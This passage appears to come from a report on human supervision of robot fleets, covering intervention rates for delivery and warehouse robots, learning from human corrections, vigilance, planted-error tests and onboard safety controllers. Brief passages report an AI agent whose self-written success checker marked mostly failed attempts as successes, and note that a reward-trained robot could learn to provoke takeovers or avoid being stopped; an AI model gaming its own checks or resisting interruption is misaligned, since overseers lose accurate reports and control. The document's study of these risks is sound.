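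The team tested the method on 100 simulated robots with ten handlers. The robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in a robotic hand. The preferred version completed more tasks than every alternative, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The alternatives included choosing robots at random and only resetting those that were stuck. In the cube task, the lead was smaller and the hands dropped the cube more often. The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the policy, so resetting a robot quickly gave it more chances to drop the cube.

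In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push small cubes to a target. The preferred version again did best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason for the small margin is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, and a policy that learns from both choices can appear uncertain when it does not need help.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by training a policy that can represent several good actions at once. The method compares the full range of actions that two copies of the policy rate as good, so two acceptable routes around an obstacle no longer count as disagreement. In a simulated cube-stacking task with four kinds of expert who worked in different ways, the fleet completed 27 tasks on average, compared with seven for a version of Fleet-DAgger. In a physical block-pushing test, the return on human effort was 4.5 times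 as high as with the earlier methods.

These experiments are good evidence that it matters which robot gets help, but a company should not expect gains this large. The simulated handlers were programs, and Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives handlers perfect awareness of every robot's situation, lets them switch between robots instantly and leaves out network delay. The measure also values all tasks equally and does not count harm to others, so a robot that blocks an ambulance is scored no differently from one that gets stuck on an empty pavement.

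### Delivery robots in Seoul and the United States

In December 2026, Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, released figures on its robots that deliver groceries from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the robots travel 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. One operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also attributes the 99.2% to the company, and neither report mentions an outside check.

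The figures are consistent. Interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of their original level, so if each still takes as long as before, one operator should be able to handle about eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24 instead of two or three. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which now gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help. Previously, they had to watch every robot continuously. The change saves a lot of labour but makes operators less likely to notice a silent failure.

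The fleet has only a little over 20 robots, so the ratio may reflect the size of the fleet more than the limit of what one person can supervise. In *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), Kim Byung-oh, head of the company's robotics laboratory, says he expects the business to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per operator, that would take 100 to 150 operators on duty at a time. Kim also wants robots to take over deliveries in bad weather, when human riders struggle, but his team is still working to make them reliable in it. A storm would then bring more orders and more help requests from the robots at the same time.

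Serve Robotics runs a much larger fleet in the United States, with about 2,050 robots in early 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). In December 2026 it announced a new model that replaces hand-written navigation rules with a learned policy. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in the early rollout, interventions fell by a third and robots moved more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places.

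It is hard to tell how much this changes the handlers' work. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that no public figure exists for how often Serve's robots need remote assistance, so the rate before the one-third cut is unknown. It also matters whether Serve counts interventions per kilometre or per hour. A robot that needs a third fewer interventions per kilometre but covers 50% more kilometres per hour needs as many interventions per hour as before. Its deliveries would arrive sooner, but a handler could not supervise more robots.

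### What the last 0.8% of the distance can hide

On a one-kilometre delivery, 0.8% of the distance is eight metres, roughly the width of a two-lane street. A robot could need a person's help to cross the only road on its route and still travel 99.2% of the distance on its own. Rojas gives no numbers but writes that interventions tend to cluster at crossings, construction zones and sudden obstacles. If that is true in Seoul, the robots need people in the places where a mistake is most likely to injure someone.

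The percentage also does not show how often people step in. Woowa Brothers' robots cover about 7,000 kilometres a month, so they travel about 56 kilometres with human help. If a typical intervention lasts 100 metres, people step in 560 times a month, or 1.3 times an hour over a 14-hour working day. If it lasts 10 metres, they step in 13 times an hour. An operator could easily answer 13 short requests an hour, but would hardly have time if each took five minutes.

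Help that does not move the robot may go uncounted. A robot that waits at a kerb for three minutes until an operator confirms that the road is clear, then crosses by itself, may record no distance with human help. The reports do not explain how the company counts such cases.

Errors that nobody corrects even raise the percentage of distance driven autonomously, because the robot is driving without help when it makes them. In one widely viewed video, a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, which means the distance counts as autonomous driving. It said that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way to them had instead caused the robot to get in the man's way.

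Serious accidents may also be too rare to appear in the data yet. Baemin's robots have travelled more than 40,000 kilometres in total, according to 변 (2026) in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. Even if they caused no serious injuries over that distance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in about 13,000 kilometres, or one every two months at the current pace.

### Short interventions in warehouses

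Warehouse robots can need help much more often and still have a high fan-out, because each intervention is short. Plus One Robotics makes arms that sort parcels and unload pallets, with remote handlers who correct them. According to the company's *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*, people intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks by a sample of 60 robots. They responded within two to five seconds, and each intervention stopped the robot for five to ten seconds.

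That is one intervention in every 66 picks. If an arm makes 1,000 picks an hour, it needs help about every four minutes. With five to ten seconds per intervention, the fan-out formula gives a limit of roughly 25 to 48 arms. The limit for the delivery robot in the first example was only 20, even though it ran for 19 minutes between interventions, almost five times as long as the arm. A handler supervising 25 arms would have to make a decision every ten seconds throughout her shift.

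Remote handlers solved more than 98% of the problems they met. If the remaining share was close to 2%, people on site had to deal with up to 76,000 problems, or more than 1,200 per robot. Plus One Robotics acknowledges that a warehouse will almost always need some local staff. Local staff are also slower than remote handlers, since a worker may have to cross a very large building to reach a stopped arm.

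The company's savings estimates are less convincing. It calculates that 300,000 interventions cost $15 million with local staff and $750,000 with remote handlers, or $50 and $2.50 each. At those prices, 3.8 million remote interventions would have saved about $180 million, but the company reports savings of nearly $5 million for 2023. Either most of the interventions happened in other years, or a typical local intervention costs far less than $50.

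### The handler's shift

The same job can involve both long stretches of waiting and sudden overload. In the simple queue with 16 robots, the handler is idle 20% of the time, but at least four robots are waiting or getting help 41% of the time. With 10 robots, she is idle half the time, and four or more need help only 6% of the time. Managers who see her idle may want to give her more robots, although that idle time keeps the queue short.

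When robots rarely request help, a handler faces the boredom that makes people miss signals in vigilance experiments. An operator in Seoul who gets 1.3 requests an hour would spend most of the day waiting. She doesn't have to keep watching every robot, so she could do other work between requests, much as people in the ThriftyDAgger experiment played cards. When a request came, she would need a moment to put that work aside and understand the situation the robot was in.

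The handler also has to understand a new scene with each request. This probably takes little time in a warehouse, where she sees another parcel on another belt. A robotaxi handler, however, may go from a blocked driveway in Phoenix to a police officer's hand signals in San Francisco. She has to set aside what she assumed about the last street, and she has a reason to hurry when the queue is long.

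May Mobility schedules regular breaks for its handlers. Such breaks are easy to give on a quiet day, but during a citywide emergency each one lengthens the queue. Neither Lee's report on the Seoul robots nor Plus One Robotics' account covers the handlers' pay, hours or location. Plus One Robotics' $2.50 per intervention is a cost to the business, not a wage. At that price, a handler who answered 60 requests an hour would cost $150 an hour.

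As fan-out rises, each further increase saves less on pay. Suppose a handler costs $20 an hour. Supervision costs about $8 per robot per hour when each handler has two or three robots, and $1 when each has 20. Going from 20 robots to 40 would save only another 50 cents per robot per hour, while each handler would get twice as many requests. A company that already has 20 robots per handler would therefore save little by raising the ratio, and it could afford to keep spare handlers on call for days when the whole fleet needs help.

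## What human corrections teach the robot

When a handler steers a robot out of trouble, she also creates a recording of what to do in that situation. Developers can add it to the policy's training data, so the robot may handle the situation alone next time and its known domain grows. Robots have learned difficult tasks partly this way, but corrections cover only the errors somebody noticed.

### How small errors grow

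A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of the situations that follow a mistake. Suppose the warehouse arm grips a bag slightly too far to the left. The bag now hangs at an angle that appears in none of the recordings, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too, and it may take the arm even further from what was recorded.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and ε the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in situations from the expert's own runs. If a bad step costs at most 1 and J is the expected total cost of a task, then

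J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The length is squared because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is at most 10 extra bad steps per task, or 40 for a task twice as long. Many robots do better than this worst case, but in some problems the number of extra bad steps does grow with the square of the task's length.

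The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, from which ThriftyDAgger and Fleet-DAgger take their names. The robot runs its own policy, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. Developers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

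J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations the robot reached over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything afterwards. If u is 5 and ε′ is again 0.001, the middle term is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200.

This result depends on several assumptions. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u × T, each round must supply unlimited data, and the training objective must be strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. The situations the robot gets into may also be harder than the expert's, which would make ε′ larger than ε. Most importantly, the expert must be able to recover from the robot's mistakes. If one wrong movement drops a glass bottle, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

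Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game, adding one lap of data per round. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

### From a takeover to a new policy

DAgger can require an expert to give steering commands while the robot is driving. People do this badly because they normally steer by feeling the effect of their last movement. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the expert decide when to take over and keep full control until handing it back. It records only the expert's actions during these takeovers.

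Kelly and colleagues trained a policy to steer a car between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds, though the last round added fewer because the policy by then needed too little help to reach that number. In simulation, the policy learned more quickly than with DAgger to avoid collisions and stay on the road. They warn that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. DAgger's bound does not automatically apply to the method, because it assumes that an expert gives the correct action for every situation the robot reaches, including those in which nobody stepped in.

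Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius that makes such corrections part of a robot's daily work. In the warehouse, one round would go as follows. The arm works while the handler watches. She sees the gripper closing on a torn seam, takes control, lifts the bag from below and hands control back. At each step, the software stores the camera images and the movement, and marks whether the arm or the handler was in control. It then sorts the steps into four classes and gives each step a weight:

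weight = the class's intended share of the training / its actual share of the data

The table uses Sirius's rules with an invented set of recordings.

| Class | Share of the data | Share of the training | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Handler's corrections | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 72% | 30% | 0.42 |

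Sirius gives no weight to the last 15 actions before a takeover because they presumably prompted the handler to step in. They span about two seconds, the average reaction time of the team's operator. Engineers then retrain the policy, test it without human help and deploy it for the next round.

On physical robots that inserted gears and packed coffee pods, the team reports a 27% improvement in success rate over earlier methods. In simulation, the policy did best when corrections made up half of the training, and worse with more or fewer. The team also tried keeping only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded attempts at one task. When they kept the attempts with the most interventions, the policy learned at least as well as from the full set, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the corrections.

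### Boxes, espresso and laundry

More recent systems also learn from the robot's own successes and failures. Physical Intelligence does this with the vision-language-action model in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A second network, called a value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, counting failure as a very large number. An action that improves this outlook by more than a set amount is labeled "positive" in the training data, and any other action is labeled "negative". The model learns from both kinds. When the robot is working, the model receives the "positive" label as an input so that it produces the better kind of action.

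Human corrections always get the "positive" label, whatever the value function's estimate. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only if the experts always give good corrections.

For a task of folding, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes, the team collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but reached about twice its starting level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled the box within the ten-minute limit in about 90% of attempts. On espresso making and varied laundry, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

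It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. The team also trained a policy to fold T-shirts and shorts without corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised its output by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have tried. They do not expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed.

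*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this approach to a humanoid shop robot, and *Learning While Deploying* (2026) extends it by training a shared policy on the experience of a whole fleet.

### Where corrections are most useful

A handler who waits for errors spends much of her time watching the robot do what it has already mastered. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. The paper's method returns objects to the starting positions from which the robot has just failed, and uses the remaining attempts for positions it has hardly tried.

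They also point out that a correction can leave out the main lesson. If the robot drops an object and the operator picks it up, the recording shows how to recover but not how to carry the object without dropping it. The operator then resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task. When the task was to put a marker in a holder, these extra demonstrations raised the success rate after the first round from 14% to 38%. After the second round, the success rates with and without them were nearly equal, differing by one percentage point (47% and 48%).

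In the final round, the full method beat HG-DAgger by 34 percentage points on the marker task, 10 on placing a nut on a peg and 16 on fitting a rope into two clips. The method also used a value function to choose among actions, so better-placed corrections account for only part of the gain.

Mulligan works because an operator can reset the scene, for example by putting a nut back where it was. Dangerous events such as a child running into the road can't be reset this way, so they remain rare in the training data. Suppose the warehouse arm misgrips one bag in 100 and bursts one in 100,000. The handler will then record about 1,000 corrections of ordinary misgrips for each burst bag, and giving all corrections ten times the weight doesn't change that ratio. A fleet of 100 arms that each handle 1,000 bags an hour would burst a bag about once an hour, which is a good reason to pool their data.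 But a careful handler also steps in before a situation becomes dangerous, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from danger.

### Late takeovers and missed errors

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks to study when people take over. Participants typically stepped in after the robot had gone a while without making progress, by which time it might have been doing the wrong thing for several seconds. A single bad action did not predict a takeover well.

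*ValueFormer* (2026) describes a way to find the start of a mistake. The researchers trained a failure detector on hand-marked errors and on labels derived from an operator's takeovers. On 24 attempts held out from training, the detector flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds. When trained on hand-marked errors alone, it flagged 35%, with a lead of 1.2 seconds. However, the researchers used the operator's takeovers to determine what counted as a mistake, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes the operator missed.

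A late takeover leaves bad actions in the training data. If the handler needs six seconds to react, an arm that makes 7.5 movements a second will have made 45 bad ones. Sirius would discard the last 15 and train on the other 30 as ordinary robot behaviour. Engineers could discard a longer stretch, but they would then lose good actions when the handler took over quickly.

Silent failures can do more harm because no takeover marks them. If the arm drips soap over three orders and nobody notices, Sirius would label every movement as normal, and the next policy would learn to repeat them. HG-DAgger learns only from the expert's actions, so it would neither copy the movements nor correct them. With π∗0.6, a person judges whether each attempt succeeded, so the error counts against the attempt only if that person sees the leak.

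Rescues cause a different problem in methods that learn from rewards, because these methods give an action credit for what happens later. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the credit shrinks by 5% with each step back in time. If the arm lets a bag slip and the handler completes the task ten steps later, the bad grip still gets 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, in credit. *TORL-VLA* (2026) addresses this by preventing success after a takeover from being credited to the robot's earlier actions.

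Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the handler's actions so that it explores similar ones. They use two value estimates to keep the bonus from spreading back to the mistakes that prompted the takeover. Otherwise, the robot could learn to make mistakes that bring the handler in. A robot rewarded only for finishing its task could instead learn to avoid being stopped.

### Handlers who correct differently

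Corrections that work individually can teach a robot the wrong behavior when combined. Datta and colleagues trained a simulated robot on 100 demonstrations, some of which passed above an obstacle and some below. Ordinary imitation learning averaged the two routes, and the robot failed to get past the point where they split in all 100 trials. The warehouse arm could fail in the same way if its handlers prefer different grips.

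*BEE* (2026) deals with such differences by measuring how much corrections vary in each direction of movement. People inserting a plug, for example, might agree on its final angle but approach the socket at different speeds. The policy follows the corrections closely where they agree and has more freedom where they vary.

Some corrections are poor. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiment, corrections scored worse than both full human demonstrations and a well-trained policy. The robot's body can also make good corrections difficult. In *BORA* (2026), operators who controlled a robot hand directly completed a twisting correction in 6 of 20 attempts, partly because its thumb moves differently from a human one. When software translated the intended twist into finger movements, they succeeded in all 20. *ROVE* (2026) therefore treats corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad.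 The π∗0.6 rule would label the 14 failed twists "positive", although the π∗0.6 robots have simple two-fingered grippers, which are easier to control.

### When retraining undoes earlier work

Retraining produces a different policy, so the old tests no longer establish the robot's known domain. Suppose the old policy succeeded on 900 of 1,000 test bags and the new one succeeds on 930. The new policy may succeed on 60 bags that the old one got wrong and fail on 30 that the old one got right. Handlers are especially likely to miss errors with those 30, because the arm used to handle them correctly.

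Amin and colleagues reduce this risk by starting each round from the original pre-trained model and training it on all the data collected for the task. They found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. Box output still fell after the first round, so new data can make a robot worse for a time.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, recommend testing each task separately, since a better overall score can hide new failures. They also want companies to treat a safety check as out of date whenever a component it depends on changes. A company can restore an earlier version of the software, but this will not undo physical damage, such as an object the robot has crushed.

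Testing each retrained policy before adopting it can also improve performance. In one simulated study that Luo and colleagues review, a system that adopted a retrained policy only after confirming an improvement succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule. But a very cautious test can block useful updates. In a synthetic experiment with 2,000 attempts per stage, one such test rejected every update, and in separate runs the robot learned better when it adopted them all.

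Another option is to leave the main policy unchanged. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to turn a few corrections into a rule for a particular situation, such as keeping a mug upright while putting it down. This limits side effects, as long as the software recognises the situation correctly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) trains a small add-on to a fixed policy after each attempt in which a person took over. The robot can benefit from a correction almost immediately, but engineers have little time to test each change.

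### What a falling takeover rate shows

If corrections work, handlers should have to take over less often. But handlers also take over less often when they notice fewer errors. The invented figures below, for 1,000 bags, show three different ways takeovers can fall by half.

| Situation | Errors | Share the handler catches | Takeovers | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
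| Better robot, equally attentive handler | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Same robot, less attentive handler | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Better robot, less attentive handler | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |

The takeover log would look the same in all three cases. In the last one, twice as many errors get through as at the start, even though the robot has improved. Automation complacency makes this a realistic danger. The missed errors could also enter the training data as normal behaviour.

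To tell these cases apart, a company has to measure the robot's errors without relying on the handler's takeovers. It can test the policy alone on a fixed set of tasks, or have someone review a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened.

Comparisons between systems need similar care. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more interventions at the start, so it had more room to improve. Mulligan's policy succeeded more often than HG-DAgger's, but Ankile and colleagues found that people controlled the robot for a similar share of the time with both. One likely reason is that Mulligan deliberately started its robot from harder positions.

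The takeover rate also leaves out most of the handler's work. Sirius needed fewer interventions with each round, but the operator still had to watch the robot constantly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the share of time under human control is a simplistic measure of workload, and that each experiment used only one operator.

Luo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human effort. Control effort is the work of taking over. Learning effort includes demonstrations, corrections and labelling attempts as successes or failures. Assurance effort includes audits, maintaining the automatic checks and approving updates. Suppose a warehouse cuts takeovers from 40 hours a week to 10, but adds 15 hours of labelling and 20 of testing new policies. Total human work rises from 40 hours a week to 45.

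Companies could save some of those hours by letting software judge the robot's attempts, but the software may misjudge them. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated experiment in which an AI agent wrote its own program to recognise success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% had failed. The agent finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

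## Ways to make the check more reliable

To find out how many errors a handler misses, a company can plant some itself and count how many she catches.

### Planted errors

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report it, the system tells her at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the tests make threats less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly get, and identify those who need more training.

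In the warehouse, software could paste a recorded leak onto the live picture of an intact bag. Suppose it did this to 3% of bags, while the arm made one real error per thousand. The handler would then see 31 errors per thousand bags instead of one. If the pasted leaks looked real and missing a test mattered as much to her as missing a leak, her best threshold β would fall from about 67 to about 2. On the earlier assumptions about her sensitivity, she would catch 88% of errors instead of half, but she would also flag about 4.5% of correct actions instead of 0.2%. If the arm lifts a bag every five seconds, that means 32 needless stops an hour. That is too many to protect $30 worth of soap, but it may be justified where a miss could injure someone.

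The scores partly reflect real performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport, and compared the results with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more of the planted items also found more of the real ones. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones, so an airport that took the scores literally would overestimate its security. A rough comparison between screeners needed about 100 planted images each, and a score reliable enough to justify sending someone for retraining needed about 200.

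Some planted images look fake. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' sample, 34% showed a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimate that removing one common flaw, items lying at odd angles, would raise the miss rate at one airport from 11.7% to 12.8%. A bigger problem for robots is that a company can plant only errors it has thought of, so a handler's high score is weak evidence that she would notice an unfamiliar error.

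Companies that run software agents have not even got this far. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures to see what the companies' automatic monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle the monitors' alerts.

Experiencing the system's errors in training can also help. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that this could happen. Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

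### Shorter watches

Operators who monitor delivery robots may watch camera feeds for long periods, according to *Attune* (2026). X-ray screeners at European airports must take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month test of this limit, in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. In the longer sessions, the share of planted items that screeners found stayed steady when the workload was low or average and fell over time only when it was high. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. The evidence for a full hour is weaker because participants could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes.

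Doctors screening for breast cancer do not seem to get worse during a session either. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who examined the mammograms of 1.07 million women. Their detection rate did not fall over 200 women in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

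These experts chose their own pace and breaks, which a person watching a moving arm cannot do. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study in which screeners' hit rate fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour when they had to look at more than 5.4 images a minute. The warehouse arm lifts 12 bags a minute, so slowing the belt may help its handler more than shortening each stretch of watching. Frequent breaks are also expensive. If handlers take a ten-minute break from watching after every 20 minutes, the warehouse needs three people for every two posts, unless they can do other useful work during the breaks.

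### Practice in doing the job by hand

A handler can also take back the robot's task for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the same kind of flight-simulator task as the earlier experiments on complacency. An automatic system monitored the engine, and participants noticed few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes. After the automatic system took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never done the monitoring themselves. This worked whether everyone got the ten minutes or only those who had been performing poorly.

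In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of systems that shift tasks between person and machine during the work. On safety-related measures, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, these systems did modestly better than fixed arrangements, by about 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). There is hardly any evidence on whether shifting tasks this way preserves people's skills. None of the studies measured skill over the long term, and the two that tested manual performance afterwards had conflicting results.

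Ten minutes of practice an hour would take a sixth of a handler's time, and a company with 20 robots per handler would have to pay for the lost supervision. Handlers could also get little practice with some robots, because a person cannot easily control a robot hand with many joints.

### Evidence before recommendations, and a second opinion

Training does little to stop people from following a machine's wrong advice. Radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong recommendation. It therefore makes sense to change what handlers see and when. A display could show the handler the evidence first, and show the machine's recommendation only after she has given her own judgement.

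In Austin, for example, the screen could have shown several seconds of video with a close-up of the bus's stop arms, along with the question "Are the arms out?" The software could then have compared her answer with its own reading and repeated the question if they differed. This takes longer than a single yes-or-no question, but the car had already stopped and could wait.

The evidence must also be able to expose the error, unlike the generic checks in the programming experiment. A clearer picture of the top of a bag will not reveal a tear underneath, but the bag's weight might. Support for such displays is still indirect, because it comes from studies of programmers and radiologists, who can spend minutes on a case.

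A second person can also check the work. In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms independently. Independence matters because two handlers who see the same reassuring message may both agree with it. The second checker should judge without seeing the first one's answer. This doubles the labour, so it suits rare, serious decisions, such as whether to pass a school bus, better than ordinary picks.

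### When two checks miss the same error

Suppose a failure detector misses 10% of errors and a handler misses 20%. The share that gets past both is

share missed by both = share missed by the detector × share of those that the handler also misses

Suppose the detector misses 10% of errors. If the handler misses 20% of those, the same share as she misses of errors in general, then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all errors get past both of them. Engineers call such misses independent. If she misses 60% of the errors the detector misses, 6% get past both. If she misses all of them, 10% get past both, and she adds no protection against missed errors.

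Unfamiliar scenes raise the figure because they are hard for both the detector and the handler. In the invented example below, they miss errors independently within each kind of scene, and their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%.

| Scene | Share of errors | Detector misses | Handler misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 4% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 64% | 65% | 41.6% |
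| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4.7% |

Together they miss more than twice the expected 2%, and nearly 90% of the errors they miss are in the unfamiliar scenes. A company that tested only familiar errors would expect 0.6% to get through, about an eighth of the true figure.

The overlap can be worse than this, because the detector learned from recorded failures and the handler from experience, and often neither includes the strange case. The detector and the handler may also depend on the same camera. When safety software shares a camera with the policy, Stanford Law School suggests extra sensors, more cautious behaviour when the view is blocked, or physical limits on the workspace. Adding a detector can also raise the handler's own miss rate, because if she knows that it usually works, she may assume all is well when it raises no alarm.

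Adding a different kind of evidence helps more than checking the same picture again. A scale under the belt would detect a half-empty bag whichever side the tear was on. But more checks also mean more false alarms. If the detector and the handler can each stop the arm, and each wrongly flags a different 2% of correct actions, the arm stops needlessly on 4% of them.

A company can measure how much the handler's misses overlap with the detector's by planting errors that the detector is known to miss and counting how many the handler catches. Multiplying their miss rates from separate tests does not measure this overlap.

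### A controller that can overrule the policy

Some protections do not depend on anyone recognising the error. Digit, a humanoid robot that works in factories and warehouses, has a separate onboard safety computer. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that this computer intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It can bring the robot to a controlled stop before the power goes off, including when the robot loses its connection. Staff on site can also intervene with a handheld control.

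Agility arrived at this design in stages. Its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall when communication failed, which created a new danger. Moving the controller on board meant it no longer depended on the connection. Agility gives no figures for how often the controller steps in or how often it fails to.

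Such a controller works only if it stays switched on, and the Volvo's own emergency braking in Tempe was switched off. The controller also cannot detect most errors in the task itself. It can keep the warehouse arm from hitting a worker, but it will not stop the arm from gently placing a leaking bag in a tray, because that breaks no safety rule.

Limits on speed and force work in a similar way. Halving an arm's speed cuts the energy of its moving parts to a quarter and gives everyone more time to react. But if the arm moves for three of the five seconds each bag takes, halving its speed raises the total to eight seconds and cuts output from 720 bags an hour to 450. A limit on grip force could prevent a crushed finger, but if it is too low, the arm will drop heavy bags.

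A company can also narrow the domain the robot may work in. Agility admits that the onboard controller was not enough to guarantee people's safety, so every Digit deployed in the field works behind physical barriers. A barrier protects a worker even when the policy, the detector and the handler are all wrong about where she is, but it also rules out most of the jobs people want humanoids to do.

Agility's next model is meant to share a space with people without barriers, keeping a safe distance and using onboard computing to detect them. Safety will then depend on the robot recognising people, which is harder to guarantee than separation by a fence. Keeping self-driving cars off freeways prevents errors there but makes trips longer.

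### Permission before each movement

A more flexible safeguard checks each action before the robot carries it out. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Or (2026), who heads the company STATE16, describes a check that can authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback such as a safe stop, or pass the decision to a person. To authorise an action, the check needs evidence, separate from the policy's own confidence, that the robot's picture of the world is reliable, that the movement is physically safe, and that the site's rules allow it.

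Or gives the example of a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The distance it needs to stop is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + safety margin

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres of clear space to stop. If it can rely on only 0.8 metres being clear, the check should not authorise the movement at that speed. The check could instead reduce the speed to 1 metre per second, at which the robot needs only 0.76 metres.

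The check can still fail if it relies on bad information. Suppose an outdated map shows the aisle as empty. The instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests lets it through. The motor controller accepts the speed because the map shows enough room. Only a check that the map is recent enough would stop the robot. Each check also takes time, and an extra tenth of a second adds 12 centimetres to the stopping distance at 1.2 metres per second. Or's paper reviews the literature and does not measure how many errors such a system would catch.

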